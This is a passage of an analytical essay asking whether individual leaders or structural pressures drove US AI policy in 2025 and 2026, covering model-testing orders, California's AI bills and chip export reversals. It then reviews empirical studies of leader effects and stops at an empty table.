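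The gentler version suits everyone involved, which is a reason to doubt it. But the Senate deadline was real, and if Cairncross was already thinking of leaving, he may not have resisted pressure to go. If Miller forced him out over his credentials, the change of gatekeeper mattered, because Cairncross had the same credentials under Wiles and kept his job. He might have left under Wiles too if he chose to go because of the election.

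The plan for replacing him changed within days. The White House first made Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, acting director. By Sunday 22 November, Trump had decided to nominate her as permanent director and have Clayton fill in until the Senate confirms her, as Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*. Clayton therefore held three posts at once, so the saying that where officials stand depends on where they sit gives no clear prediction of his views.

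*Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reports a former official's view that the arrangement could concentrate more authority in the White House. A senior administration official replied that it was temporary. Another former official complained that constant turnover had left the country with no cyber leadership team. Such turnover can matter even if each replacement holds the same views as the last, because a new director needs months to learn the job and get to know people in other agencies.

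It is too early to judge Clayton as czar, Miller as chief of staff or Davies as Cairncross's likely successor. The task force's recommendations will be an early test of Miller, who will have some say in what reaches Trump and in what form. They could also show how much support for oversight the administration lost when Wiles left, given that Bessent, her main ally on the issue, is still at the Treasury.

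## The cases compared, and what technology, elections and markets explain

The table compares the six episodes. Its third column applies Greenstein's second test.

| Episode | Who was pivotal | Would a likely substitute have done the same? | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dismissal of Altman | Each of the four directors who voted for it; the staff, acting together, for his return | Uncertain for the directors; probably yes for Satya Nadella | The dismissal lasted five days, but the board's membership changed for good |
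| Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | Hegseth, Trump and Amodei in the escalation; two appeals judges in upholding one designation | Probably yes for the Pentagon's demand and Amodei's refusal; probably not for the full sanctions | Partly: the designation stands, but a court blocked the wider measures |
| Executive order on model review | Trump; Sacks, for the cancellation and probably the 30-day limit | Probably not for Sacks, since few people could have phoned Trump that morning | The delay lasted 12 days; the 30-day limit remains |
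| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Lutnick, whose signature the law required; possibly Andy Jassy, for the timing | Probably yes for Lutnick; other companies also called officials | The controls lasted 18 days; the labs have been more careful since |
| Lab heads' attempts to slow down | Nobody, for the pace of development; Zuckerberg, for having a text ready to sign | Probably yes for most of the accord's content | The promises of audits stand, without a limit on speed |
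| Changes of officials | Nobody clearly, before November; perhaps Stephen Miller, for Cairncross's departure | Mostly yes, since voluntary reviews continued | Too early to judge November's changes |

In nearly every row of the table, someone was pivotal to something, so the weak claim is well supported. The strong claim has less support. Only the Pentagon dispute and the executive order offer reasonable evidence both that a different person would have acted differently and that the difference lasted. The OpenAI board episode may be a third. Even this count probably overstates the support for the strong claim, because these episodes became famous through quarrels between well-known people.

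### Model testing under Biden and Trump

An analyst who knew nothing about these people could still have predicted a good deal from what governments did about testing. In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to promise internal and external testing of new models before release. That October Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute examine their major models before and after release.

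Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That June his officials dropped "safety" from the institute's name, calling it CAISI. But they kept the institute and its testing agreements, and by June 2026 five companies had agreed to let it test their models. Trump then signed his own order on voluntary reviews. By July the government was approving the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic before wide release. Axios wrote that this "would have been unthinkable just months ago".

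Britain followed a similar path. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a testing institute in 2023, and Keir Starmer's Labour government kept it. The institute was one of the bodies that tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026.

Biden, Trump, Sunak and Starmer agree on little else, so their shared policy probably has causes other than their personalities. Every government wants to know what a model can do before someone uses it to attack the country's banks. Tests cost little, and the labs have the models and most of the experts. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that less than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government. Any president therefore needs the labs' help, which favors voluntary agreements. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under Biden, thought that by mid-2026 the Trump administration's approach was right in the circumstances, though he said the country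 "should never have been here".

Mythos strengthened the case for testing, but if Amodei had cancelled the model, officials would have faced much the same problem within weeks because of GPT-5.5.

Such a jump in capability can make leaders matter less. Suppose a cautious official acts once the danger from AI passes 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a relaxed one acts once it passes 7. If the danger rises by one point every six months, the relaxed official acts a year and a half later, so it matters a great deal which of them is in office. If a new model raises the danger from 3 to 8 in a day, both act immediately. Biden's team resembled the cautious official, since it ordered companies to report tests when models could do far less. Trump's team resembled the relaxed one until April 2026.

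After Mythos, people from rival camps moved toward accepting reviews, and even Sacks agreed to them once they were shorter. They still disagreed about how strict the reviews should be, but few argued against having any.

The governments did not arrive at similar policies independently, so the convergence is weaker evidence against the importance of individuals than it first appears. The British and American institutes worked together from the start, and Trump inherited a testing centre that already had agreements with the labs. Keeping such a centre is much easier than founding one. The policy of 2026 may therefore be partly due to the fairly small group of people who set up the institutes in 2023, which supports the view that individuals matter.

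The differences between the two presidents also mattered. Biden's order was compulsory and covered whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards, the kind of weakness Amazon later found in Fable. Trump scrapped that requirement and went more than sixteen months without putting a general review system in its place. An unnamed source told Axios that an agreed scale for the severity of such weaknesses might have avoided the export controls on Anthropic. The claim is hard to check, but the gap left officials to improvise.

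Funding also appears to have fallen short of the policy's needs. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan. Axios put its budget at $15 million, and the Associated Press later gave a lower figure. Both presidents wanted the government to test models, but that doesn't mean either built an organisation that could do it well.

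### Voters and the midterm elections

Public opinion also favored testing, though it is harder to show that this changed anyone's mind. On 22 May, the day after Trump called off the signing, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of Republican voters. Kahn reported that 79 percent wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The poll may overstate support, because the institute campaigns for strict rules and few people will tell a pollster that they oppose checking whether a product is safe.

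The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. Americans had been telling pollsters since 2023 that they wanted AI regulated, but Trump spent 2025 removing rules. Public opinion may have made the 2026 reviews politically safe, but it can't explain why the reviews came that June, because it had favored regulation for three years.

The midterm elections of 3 November have a similar timing problem, since they came after both the June order and the September accord. They could have influenced those decisions only if officials and companies anticipated the result. Some did, and *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress by 2 October. But that was after Trump and the lab heads signed the accord, and four months after the order.

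The election did change what companies did afterwards. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) explained that Democrats won both houses, which will let them investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees. Technology companies had given more than $600 million to Republican campaign groups. Within days, AI companies were hiring people close to the Democrats and signalling that they would accept regulation. *트럼프와 밀착했던 美 빅테크 '역풍'⋯공화당도 '거리두기'* (김, 2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had hired a daughter of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. The same executives ran these companies before and after the vote, so their characters can't explain the change.

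The evidence about the White House is weaker. Three days after the election, the White House cancelled a meeting of the technology council that Sacks co-chairs, whose members include Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026) linked the cancellation to the election results. But the White House gave no reason, and technology shares had fallen sharply the day before, according to 凤凰网's *科技股大跌次日，美国白宫突然取消顶级科技顾问会议* (2026). A scheduling problem would also explain the cancellation.

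Voters did not give the new Congress a clear mandate on testing, either. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had decided votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. More than 30 measures to restrict data centers passed, which suggests that voters who cared about AI were mostly concerned about data centers near their homes.

### Newsom's two decisions on AI safety

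Different leaders have adopted similar policies on testing. In California, by contrast, the same governor responded differently to two bills from one state senator, Scott Wiener.

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down and pay for outside audits. The state could have sued developers whose models caused such harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings.

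Exactly a year later, he signed the narrower SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require audits or a way to shut models down, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation.

A fixed trait of Newsom's, such as friendliness to the technology industry, cannot explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and then signed SB 53. The bills were different, and so were the circumstances. After the veto, Newsom asked experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but had given SB 1047 only lukewarm support. In July 2025 the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a plan to discourage states from regulating AI, but had not passed any federal safety rules instead.

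But the comparison does not show that Newsom was dispensable. Suppose SB 1047 scores 7 on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10 and SB 53 scores 3. A governor who will sign anything up to 4 would veto SB 1047 and sign SB 53 without changing his mind. If his limit were 8 instead, he would have signed SB 1047 in 2024, and Wiener would then have had little reason to write a weaker bill. California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than forty years, so in practice a bill stricter than the governor will accept does not become law.

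Newsom therefore probably passes Greenstein's first test in 2024, and may pass the second. California, which Democrats control, could well have had a governor closer to Wiener's views, though any governor would have heard the same warnings about driving the industry away. An analyst would have needed to know both Newsom's limit and the contents of the bill to predict either decision.

### Reversals on chip sales to China

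American policy on selling AI chips to China changed direction several times under one president. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to satisfy earlier American limits. It reversed that decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia and AMD then agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. By late 2025 the administration was allowing sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent fee. In November 2026 it tightened the rules again.

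An explanation based on a few individuals would start with Huang, who runs Nvidia and can reach Trump directly. He told House members in December 2026 that he and the president had settled the H200 fee between them. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Trump opened at 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump decided on 25. Sacks was also "instrumental" in the deal to allow the sales, according to the Revolving Door Project.

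A structural explanation would start with what each side stood to gain. Huang estimated that the Chinese market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year. China controls most of the world's supply of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need, and the two governments were trying to end a trade war. The table shows how well each explanation fits the main decisions.

| Decision | Huang's access to Trump | Commercial and diplomatic stakes |
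|---|---|---|
| H20 ban, April 2025 | Fits badly, because Nvidia opposed it | Fits fairly well, since the trade war was escalating |
| H20 reversal, July 2025 | Fits well, since Huang had met Trump days earlier | Fits well, since Lutnick said it was part of a deal over magnets |
| H200 approval, late 2025 | Fits well, since Huang wanted the sales | Fits well, since the two countries had agreed a truce that autumn |
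| 25 percent fee | Fits well, by Huang's own account | Explains why both sides wanted a deal, but not the figure |
| Tighter rules, November 2026 | Fits badly, because Trump was helping Huang at the time | Fits partly, since worries about smuggling had grown but the truce still held |

The two approvals fit both explanations, so they give little reason to prefer either. Huang may have persuaded Trump, or Trump may have wanted to give China something and found Huang's arguments convenient. The fee is the best evidence for Huang's personal influence. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter of 2026. If the fee applied to all of that, the government's share was $600 million. It would have been $1.2 billion at Trump's first figure and $360 million at Huang's.

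But neither man could make China buy the chips. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing was issuing its own import licences case by case. It gave its first approvals, for ByteDance and Tencent, in August, after Chinese chipmakers had taken much of the market (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Even in the third quarter, sales were only about a tenth of the market Huang had described. A model that included only Trump and Huang would explain the US approval much better than the number of chips sold.

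### Huang's eleven days away from Nvidia

Huang's brief absence from Nvidia in November 2026 made it possible to see what happened without him. He resigned on 12 November after revelations about his private life, including a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom some accuse of ties to Chinese intelligence. She had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Huang later told the Senate that he had never given her sensitive or confidential information. Nvidia took him back on 23 November, under pressure from Trump.

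Three days after he left, the Commerce Department's export bureau announced a rule on foreign data centers that rent out American chips. It requires licences for chips in centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Officials could hardly have written the rule in three days, so Huang's absence probably did not cause it, though the scandal may have sped it up.

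The Commerce Department's announcement of the rule (BIS, 2026) is unusual because it says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This could mean that Bessent was widening his role in AI policy, or that Commerce wanted someone else to take the blame for an unwelcome rule. Either way, it would be a mistake to credit the rule to Lutnick because his department issued it.

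Nvidia also behaved differently with Huang gone. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. The government still permitted those sales. This is some evidence on Greenstein's second test, because two people held the same office within a week and only one of them was selling to China. But Huang might have stopped the shipments too, because the scandal had made every such sale harder to defend. The company's new chair also said the board recognised that national security was changing its market.

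Trump's friendship helped Huang recover his post at Nvidia, but American controls kept getting tighter. On the day Nvidia reinstated him, Washington put Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its trade blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026). His access to the White House was most obvious at this time. Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of the job, and Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board, according to Huang's testimony as reported in Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

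His reinstatement may even have made later controls more likely. Analysts quoted in The Star's *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) expected it to build support for controls in both parties. Republicans had already begun to act. Four days before his return, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee had published the licence records. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that they showed the administration had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China in six months, some to companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms.

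Huang told the Senate in a written statement that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. This understates his role, since two days earlier he had described haggling with the president over the fee. But the events of November support his larger point that policy does not necessarily follow his wishes.

### A middle view

These findings may fit together if structure (the technology, the market, public opinion and the balance of power in Congress) sets the direction of policy, while individuals decide its timing, wording and targets. This view is attractive because it would allow for both the similar policies of Biden and Trump and the influence of a phone call to the right person.

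The executive order on model review fits this pattern well, since some kind of review was very likely after Mythos, but individuals decided its date and maximum length. Newsom's decisions also fit if we count strictness among the things individuals decide.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an exception, because Hegseth and Trump chose the direction of policy as well as the details. The department valued Claude, the administration wanted the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, and officials were courting Anthropic again within weeks of the sanctions. All of this favoured keeping the company's models. A military buyer's dislike of conditions could explain why the department ended the contract, but not why Hegseth and Trump tried to cut the company off from so much other business.

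The middle view is useful only if an analyst says in advance which way structural pressures will push policy. Otherwise, a defender could reply that Hegseth and Trump only chose a target. Every policy has a target, so the same reply would work in any case and the view could never be wrong.

The chip reversals suggest why the middle view works in some cases and fails in others. The technology, public opinion and the largest labs' warnings all favored some form of review after Mythos, so it mattered less who was in charge. In chip policy, commercial interests and the truce with Beijing favored sales, while fear of Chinese military power favored a ban. When strong pressures conflict, a president can find plenty of support for either choice, and Trump made both at different times.

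Compulsory testing could provide clearer evidence in 2027 of how much individuals matter. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill early in the year that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models, and thinks Trump might sign it. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats could end up with 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. But Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. If every member voted, overriding it would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. If Trump signs such a bill, after starting his term by scrapping Biden's reporting rules, the structural explanation will look much stronger. If he vetoes it and Congress can't override him, one person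 will have decided policy against most of the pressures described here.

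## What studies of political and business leaders have measured

A single case, such as Trump signing or vetoing a testing law in 2027, usually has several possible explanations. Economists and political scientists have tried to get around this by pooling data on hundreds of leaders and measuring how much outcomes change when the leader changes. A leader effect is the part of the variation in outcomes that is due to who the leader is. The main studies cover economic growth, company accounts, crime and sport rather than AI policy, so they can only suggest which kinds of office and decision allow individuals to affect outcomes.

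### Leaders who died by chance

Comparing results under one leader with results under the next can give a misleading measure of how much leaders matter, because leaders seldom change at random. According to the encyclopedia entry *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, coups are less likely when an economy is growing, and American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. A change in growth may therefore cause a change of leader, rather than the other way round.

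Suppose a company's profit margin varies around 10 percent whoever runs it, and the board dismisses the chief executive after any year below 5 percent. The year after a dismissal will usually be better because the bad year was unusual, so nearly every new chief executive will appear to have improved the company's performance.

One remedy is to study leadership changes whose timing was unrelated to performance. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Among 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 77 such deaths and could measure economic growth before and after 57 of them. They excluded assassinations, which may be more likely when a country is already in trouble.

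One of their cases is Samora Machel of Mozambique, who died in a plane crash in 1986. The economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year during his eleven years in power and grew by 2.4 percent a year afterwards. This is weaker evidence of a leader's effect than it looks, because growth fluctuates for many reasons and hardly changed after many of the other deaths.

Jones and Olken tested whether growth changed more around these leaders' deaths than it normally does. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the average in the five years after. If yearly growth has variance σ² and leaders make no difference, the gap between the two averages has variance 2σ²/5. They divided each squared gap by that amount and averaged the results to get a statistic they call J. J should be close to 1 if leaders don't matter, and it was 1.31.

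The standard deviation of yearly growth in these countries was about 6 percentage points, so σ² is 36. A leader who is one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about √(0.31 × 36/5), or 1.5 points of growth a year. This assumes that successors resemble the dead leader no more than anyone else would. If they resemble the leader more than that, the true effect is larger. Luck alone would have produced a result this strong about 2 percent or 6 percent of the time, depending on the test.

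The effect came from autocracies. For the 29 autocrats in the sample, J was 1.62, which implies an effect of 2.1 points of growth a year. For the 22 democratic leaders it was 1.00, so their deaths had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, Jones and Olken found a strong effect for the nine who ruled without political parties but could not detect one for the 15 whose countries had parties. These groups are small, but one would expect this pattern if leaders are replaceable because other people have the power to object.

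The method suits the strong claim about AI policy unusually well because it compares a leader with the person who took over, which is close to Greenstein's second test. Growth is a very demanding outcome, though, which limits how far the results seem to count against explaining American policy by who is president. A president who cannot noticeably speed up a large economy can still revoke an executive order in a morning. Jones and Olken also looked at policies, and found that inflation changed after autocrats died but not after democratic leaders did. They found no strong evidence of changes in government spending, trade or war, though they had little data on some of these.

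Constraints on officials also vary within a democracy. Congress must approve a budget, but Lutnick could send his licensing letter to Anthropic without a vote or another department's approval. In that one respect, his position was closer to that of a ruler without a legislature, although the president could have overruled him.

The finding about democracies is also disputed. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated how much individual leaders contributed to economic growth, and found that these contributions differed at least as much in democracies as in autocracies. It also found that few leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth, so even if we are fairly sure that leaders matter in general, it is hard to tell whether a particular one helped or hurt growth.

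### Assassins who missed

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007 draft; final version published in 2009) uses another source of chance by comparing leaders whom assassins killed with leaders who survived attempts by luck. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb would probably have killed him. Bad weather had stopped him from flying back to Berlin, so he had to catch an early train.

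"Hit or Miss? The Effect of Assassinations on Institutions and War" counts 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which succeeded. The main comparison covers the 251 attempts in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb. Before these attacks, governments whose leaders died were much like those whose leaders survived, which supports the idea that chance decided the outcome.

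Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after assassins killed an autocrat than after they tried and failed. The difference was still visible ten years later. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on a country's institutions.

Jones and Olken's comparison of successful and failed assassination attempts is good evidence that whether an attempt succeeds can change a country's history, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of replacing one person with another. An assassination also causes fear, anger and grief. Most of what follows an assassination doesn't happen when a president replaces a chief of staff. Failed attempts have effects too. Jones and Olken found some signs that they make democracy slightly less likely, perhaps because surviving autocrats crack down, so the comparison measures the difference between the effects of an assassination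 and those of a failed attempt.

### Executives who change companies

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed business leaders from one employer to another. If a manager buys many rival firms at one company and does the same at the next, the habit may belong to the manager. They identified slightly more than 500 top executives who had spent at least three years at each of two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999, and collected the financial accounts of about 600 firms.

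The study first predicted each firm's policies from its history, its finances and the year, then added the managers' identities and measured how much the predictions improved. The table gives the share of variation explained, adjusted for the number of variables.

| Company policy or result | Without managers | Adding chief executives | Adding finance chiefs and other top executives |
|---|---|---|---|
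| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% |
| Interest coverage (how easily profits pay the interest on debt) | 31% | 31% | 41% |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Research spending | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Return on assets | 72% | 74% | 77% |

Executives below the top explained more of the variation in acquisitions and research spending than chief executives did. Division heads and chief operating officers accounted for most of the variation in acquisitions that was linked to executives. If the same is true of frontier labs, lists of five famous chief executives leave out people whose habits matter at least as much.

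Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have shown that managers cause these differences. A board that has decided to expand by buying competitors, for example, will look for a chief executive who has done it before, so the new executive's "style" partly reflects the board's plan.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, tested this by comparing departures that had outside causes with those the company brought about. After departures with outside causes, firms' policies changed no more than usual. After the others, policies changed a lot, especially where the board probably had many candidates to choose from. They also found that managers did not carry their styles from one employer to the next. Their evidence suggests that executives do differ and that boards choose them for those differences.

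On this view, a change of chief executive can matter a great deal, but the people who decide on the change deserve the most attention. The same would apply to a president who appoints an AI czar.

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, later tried to reproduce Bertrand and Schoar's results and generally got weaker ones. They also randomly shuffled the managers' periods of employment, crediting executives with years that were not theirs. These made-up careers explained company policies about as well as the real ones, so the method cannot show that managers' personal styles are real.

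In a later study in the same tradition, *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) tracked executives across firms and found that they differ in how much they expose a company to market-wide movements. The finding is plausible, but it rests on much the same kind of comparison as the earlier work, so it should be put through the same shuffling test.

### How much of the chief-executive effect is luck?

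Many studies of chief executives measure how much of the variation in profits can be explained by differences between executives' averages. These studies don't follow executives from one company to another. The management scholar Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that much of the apparent effect of chief executives is due to chance.

Chief executives can appear to influence company results even when they have no effect. A sample of 100 companies over 20 years, with a new chief executive every five years, contains 2,000 yearly results and 400 chief executives. Even if every result is a random number, the chief executives' five-year averages will differ a little by luck. Those averages will appear to explain (400 − 1)/(2,000 − 1) of the variation, or about 20 percent. A study that reports a 20 percent effect under these conditions therefore provides no evidence that chief executives matter.

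Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that multilevel modelling, a different statistical technique, handles this noise better and gives an effect much larger than chance would produce. Fitza answered that most of the effect was still luck. His basic warning is clearly right, and the dispute is over how much of the effect remains after correcting for chance. Random numbers are also too simple a benchmark for a company, because real profits have good and bad stretches that last several years, and a chief executive who happens to serve during a good stretch will get the credit.

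### Shuffling the leaders

*Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) introduces a test that allows for such stretches. The test calculates how well the identities of the real leaders explain the results. It then shuffles the order of leaders within each country or company, keeping the length of each one's time in office, and repeats the calculation. Many shuffles show how often a shuffled history fits as well as the true one.

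Suppose, for example, that a country grows by 4, 5, 4 and 5 percent under its first leader, who serves for four years, and by 1 and 2 percent under its second, who serves for two. The leaders' averages are 4.5 and 1.5, and they explain 89 percent of the variation in growth. If we put the two-year leader first instead, that leader gets the years of 4 and 5 percent, the other gets 4, 5, 1 and 2, and the averages explain only 22 percent. The real order fits far better, as we would expect if the leaders differ in their effect on growth. One country proves nothing, because there are only two possible orders and a recession could have started at the handover. But luck is a poor explanation if the real order also fits far better across 150 countries.

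When Berry and Fowler randomly shuffled American mayors' terms of office, the false terms explained an average of 61 percent of the variation in employment, the same share as the real terms. A researcher who looked only at the figure for the real terms might have concluded that mayors have a large effect on the economy.

| Leaders | Where the test found an effect | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
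| National leaders, all countries | Economic growth, about 24 percent of the variation | |
| Always autocratic countries | Economic growth, about 23 percent, just short of significance | |
| Always democratic countries | | Economic growth |
| US state governors | State revenue, federal aid, property crime | Personal income, employment |
| US city mayors | | Income, employment, public jobs and pay, crime |
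| Chief executives of large US firms | Cash holdings | Profits, investment, debt, advertising and other measures |
| Coaches in six American sports competitions | Wins, 21 to 30 percent of the variation | |

The national results closely match those of Jones and Olken, including the size of the effect, although the method is different and the data go back to 1876. This agreement makes both sets of results more believable. The failure to find an effect in democracies may mean that their leaders can do little about growth, or that elections select people who would do about equally well.

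Berry and Fowler tested whether chief executives affected nine outcomes at nearly 600 companies and found a significant effect on one, cash holdings. If nine independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 37 percent, so this effect may be due to chance. Their simulations suggest that the test usually detects leader effects that account for 15 percent of the variation in an outcome but often misses those that account for 5 percent. Chief executives could therefore have a modest effect on profits that the test missed.

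Leaders' effects could also be slow. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, a 2020 study of how chief executives spend their time, found that a new chief executive takes three years to make a difference. Berry and Fowler assume in their main analysis that leaders affect results only while they are in office, so a delay makes it harder to separate one leader's effect from the next's. If the delay is three years, CAISI's results would probably reveal little about Chris Fall, who ran the centre for three months. The delay matters less for a decision to release or withhold a model, which takes effect at once.

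Governors are the most useful comparison for AI policy. Who governs a state clearly affects how much money it raises, since governors can propose taxes. It has little visible effect on residents' income, which governors cannot directly control. Party alone does not explain the differences between governors, which hardly changed when Berry and Fowler removed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans. If AI policy follows the same pattern, a commerce secretary would matter more to the terms of a licence than to how quickly AI advances. Mayors are an exception to this pattern, because they appoint police chiefs but the test found no effect on crime. However, the test was less sensitive for mayors than for most other leaders.

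Formal authority over colleagues may also have little effect. *Swineherds and Hogs on Ice* applied the same test to the chief judges of American states and found no evidence that their personal leadership affected how often their courts agreed. Chief judges have some control over procedure but cannot tell the other judges how to vote.

Leaders' effects are clearest in sport, probably because a coach has one aim and the results are easy to count. But judging an individual coach still takes a long time. Berry and Fowler needed at least five seasons of results to show that any coach in the National Football League was better than average. Adam Walsh, who coached the Rams in 1945, had the best first season on record, but in simulations where every coach was equally good, at least one matched it 62 percent of the time. A football team plays many games a season against known opponents under fixed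 rules, whereas Lutnick had handled two major disputes over frontier models by the autumn of 2026, with no standard measure of success for either.

### Leaders who skipped the usual selection

All these tests measure differences between people who got the job. If a company rejects every unusual candidate, those who remain will behave alike, and replacing one with another will change little, even though a person picked at random might ruin the company.

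In the formula behind Jones and Olken's test, the extra variation in growth after a leader's death depends on how much a leader's quality affects growth, how much leaders vary, and how similar successive leaders are. If successors are always nearly identical to the leaders they replace, the test will find no effect, however powerful the office is.

In *Indispensable* (2012), the political scientist Gautam Mukunda offers a theory of when individual leaders matter. Most organisations filter their leaders by keeping candidates for years in lesser posts, where colleagues can judge them and block those who seem too strange or risky. The survivors are usually competent and similar, so any of them would have done much the same. Unfiltered leaders get round this process through an accident, an inheritance, a sudden rise or a crisis. They differ most from the people who would otherwise have held the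 job, and they tend to be either very good or very bad, because the filter that blocks dangerous candidates also blocks brilliant ones.

Mukunda tested this on American presidents by sorting them by how long they had served in important offices and comparing the groups in historians' rankings. Unfiltered presidents, those with little such experience, were more common near both the top and the bottom of the rankings. Abraham Lincoln, who had served one term in Congress and some years in a state legislature, is the best-known example of an unfiltered president.

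The theory is persuasive, but the test is weakened because voters and parties may turn to outsiders when the country is already in trouble. Lincoln would have faced secession whatever his character. Historians' rankings also partly reflect how dramatic the times were, since they tend to give their highest and lowest marks to presidents who governed during disasters. The sample is also small, with fewer than fifty presidents.

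Company founders are among the least filtered business leaders, because nobody promoted them into the job. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg all helped to found the labs or companies that made them important, while Satya Nadella and Andy Jassy spent decades rising inside Microsoft and Amazon. Mukunda's theory predicts that replacing Nadella or Jassy would have less effect on what their companies do than replacing a founder would. Nadella's part in the OpenAI episode fits that prediction.

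This also limits what we can learn about AI from the chief-executive studies. Berry and Fowler's sample consists of large, established American firms, whose boards usually select the chief executive with some care. Executives chosen this way might well make little measurable difference, but that would not show that the founder of a young company makes little difference too. Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes, is more like the autocrats without parties than a typical chief executive, at least inside his own company.

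But founders are selected differently. Investors, customers and employees abandon most start-ups, and the founders still running frontier labs are those who were willing and able to raise billions and could persuade scarce researchers to join them. They may therefore be much alike in ambition and willingness to grow quickly, but quite different in traits that did not affect whether their companies survived, such as how they treat a board or whether they accept military work.

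Political outsiders can be sorted in a similar way. Trump had held no political or military office before 2017, which made him the least filtered president on record. By his second term voters knew him well, but he was no more like the other politicians who might have won than before. Hegseth came to the Pentagon from television and the National Guard, and the Senate confirmed him only when the vice president broke a tie. Under the theory, we would expect his likely substitutes to have behaved differently, and the sanctions on Anthropic are consistent with that. Jay Clayton had run two federal agencies before he became AI czar, so he is more likely to act as his substitutes would.

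But the White House also screens candidates for agreement with the president, so Hegseth may be unusual for a defense secretary but much like anyone else Trump would have chosen.

Theory also gives a reason to expect larger differences in a field such as AI. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos argue that managers in complex surroundings put their limited attention into what they already understand, which magnifies small differences in expertise. A lab head who began in security research may spend the week on jailbreaks, while an equally able one who began in consumer products spends it on customers. After a year, their companies would look quite different. The model predicts smaller differences in simpler surroundings, where managers turn their attention to wherever the problem is. The paper doesn't measure these effects, but its model matches Greenstein's view that a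 leader's character can matter more in new and complicated situations.

### Measuring personality at a distance

To predict what a particular leader will do, an analyst needs to measure that leader's personality, not just know that leaders sometimes matter. But presidents and chief executives rarely complete psychologists' questionnaires.

The political psychologist Margaret Hermann developed the best-known substitute for testing leaders directly, a method of inferring seven traits from the way a leader talks. Human coders or a computer program count certain words and phrases and turn the counts into percentages.

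| Trait | What raises the score |
|---|---|
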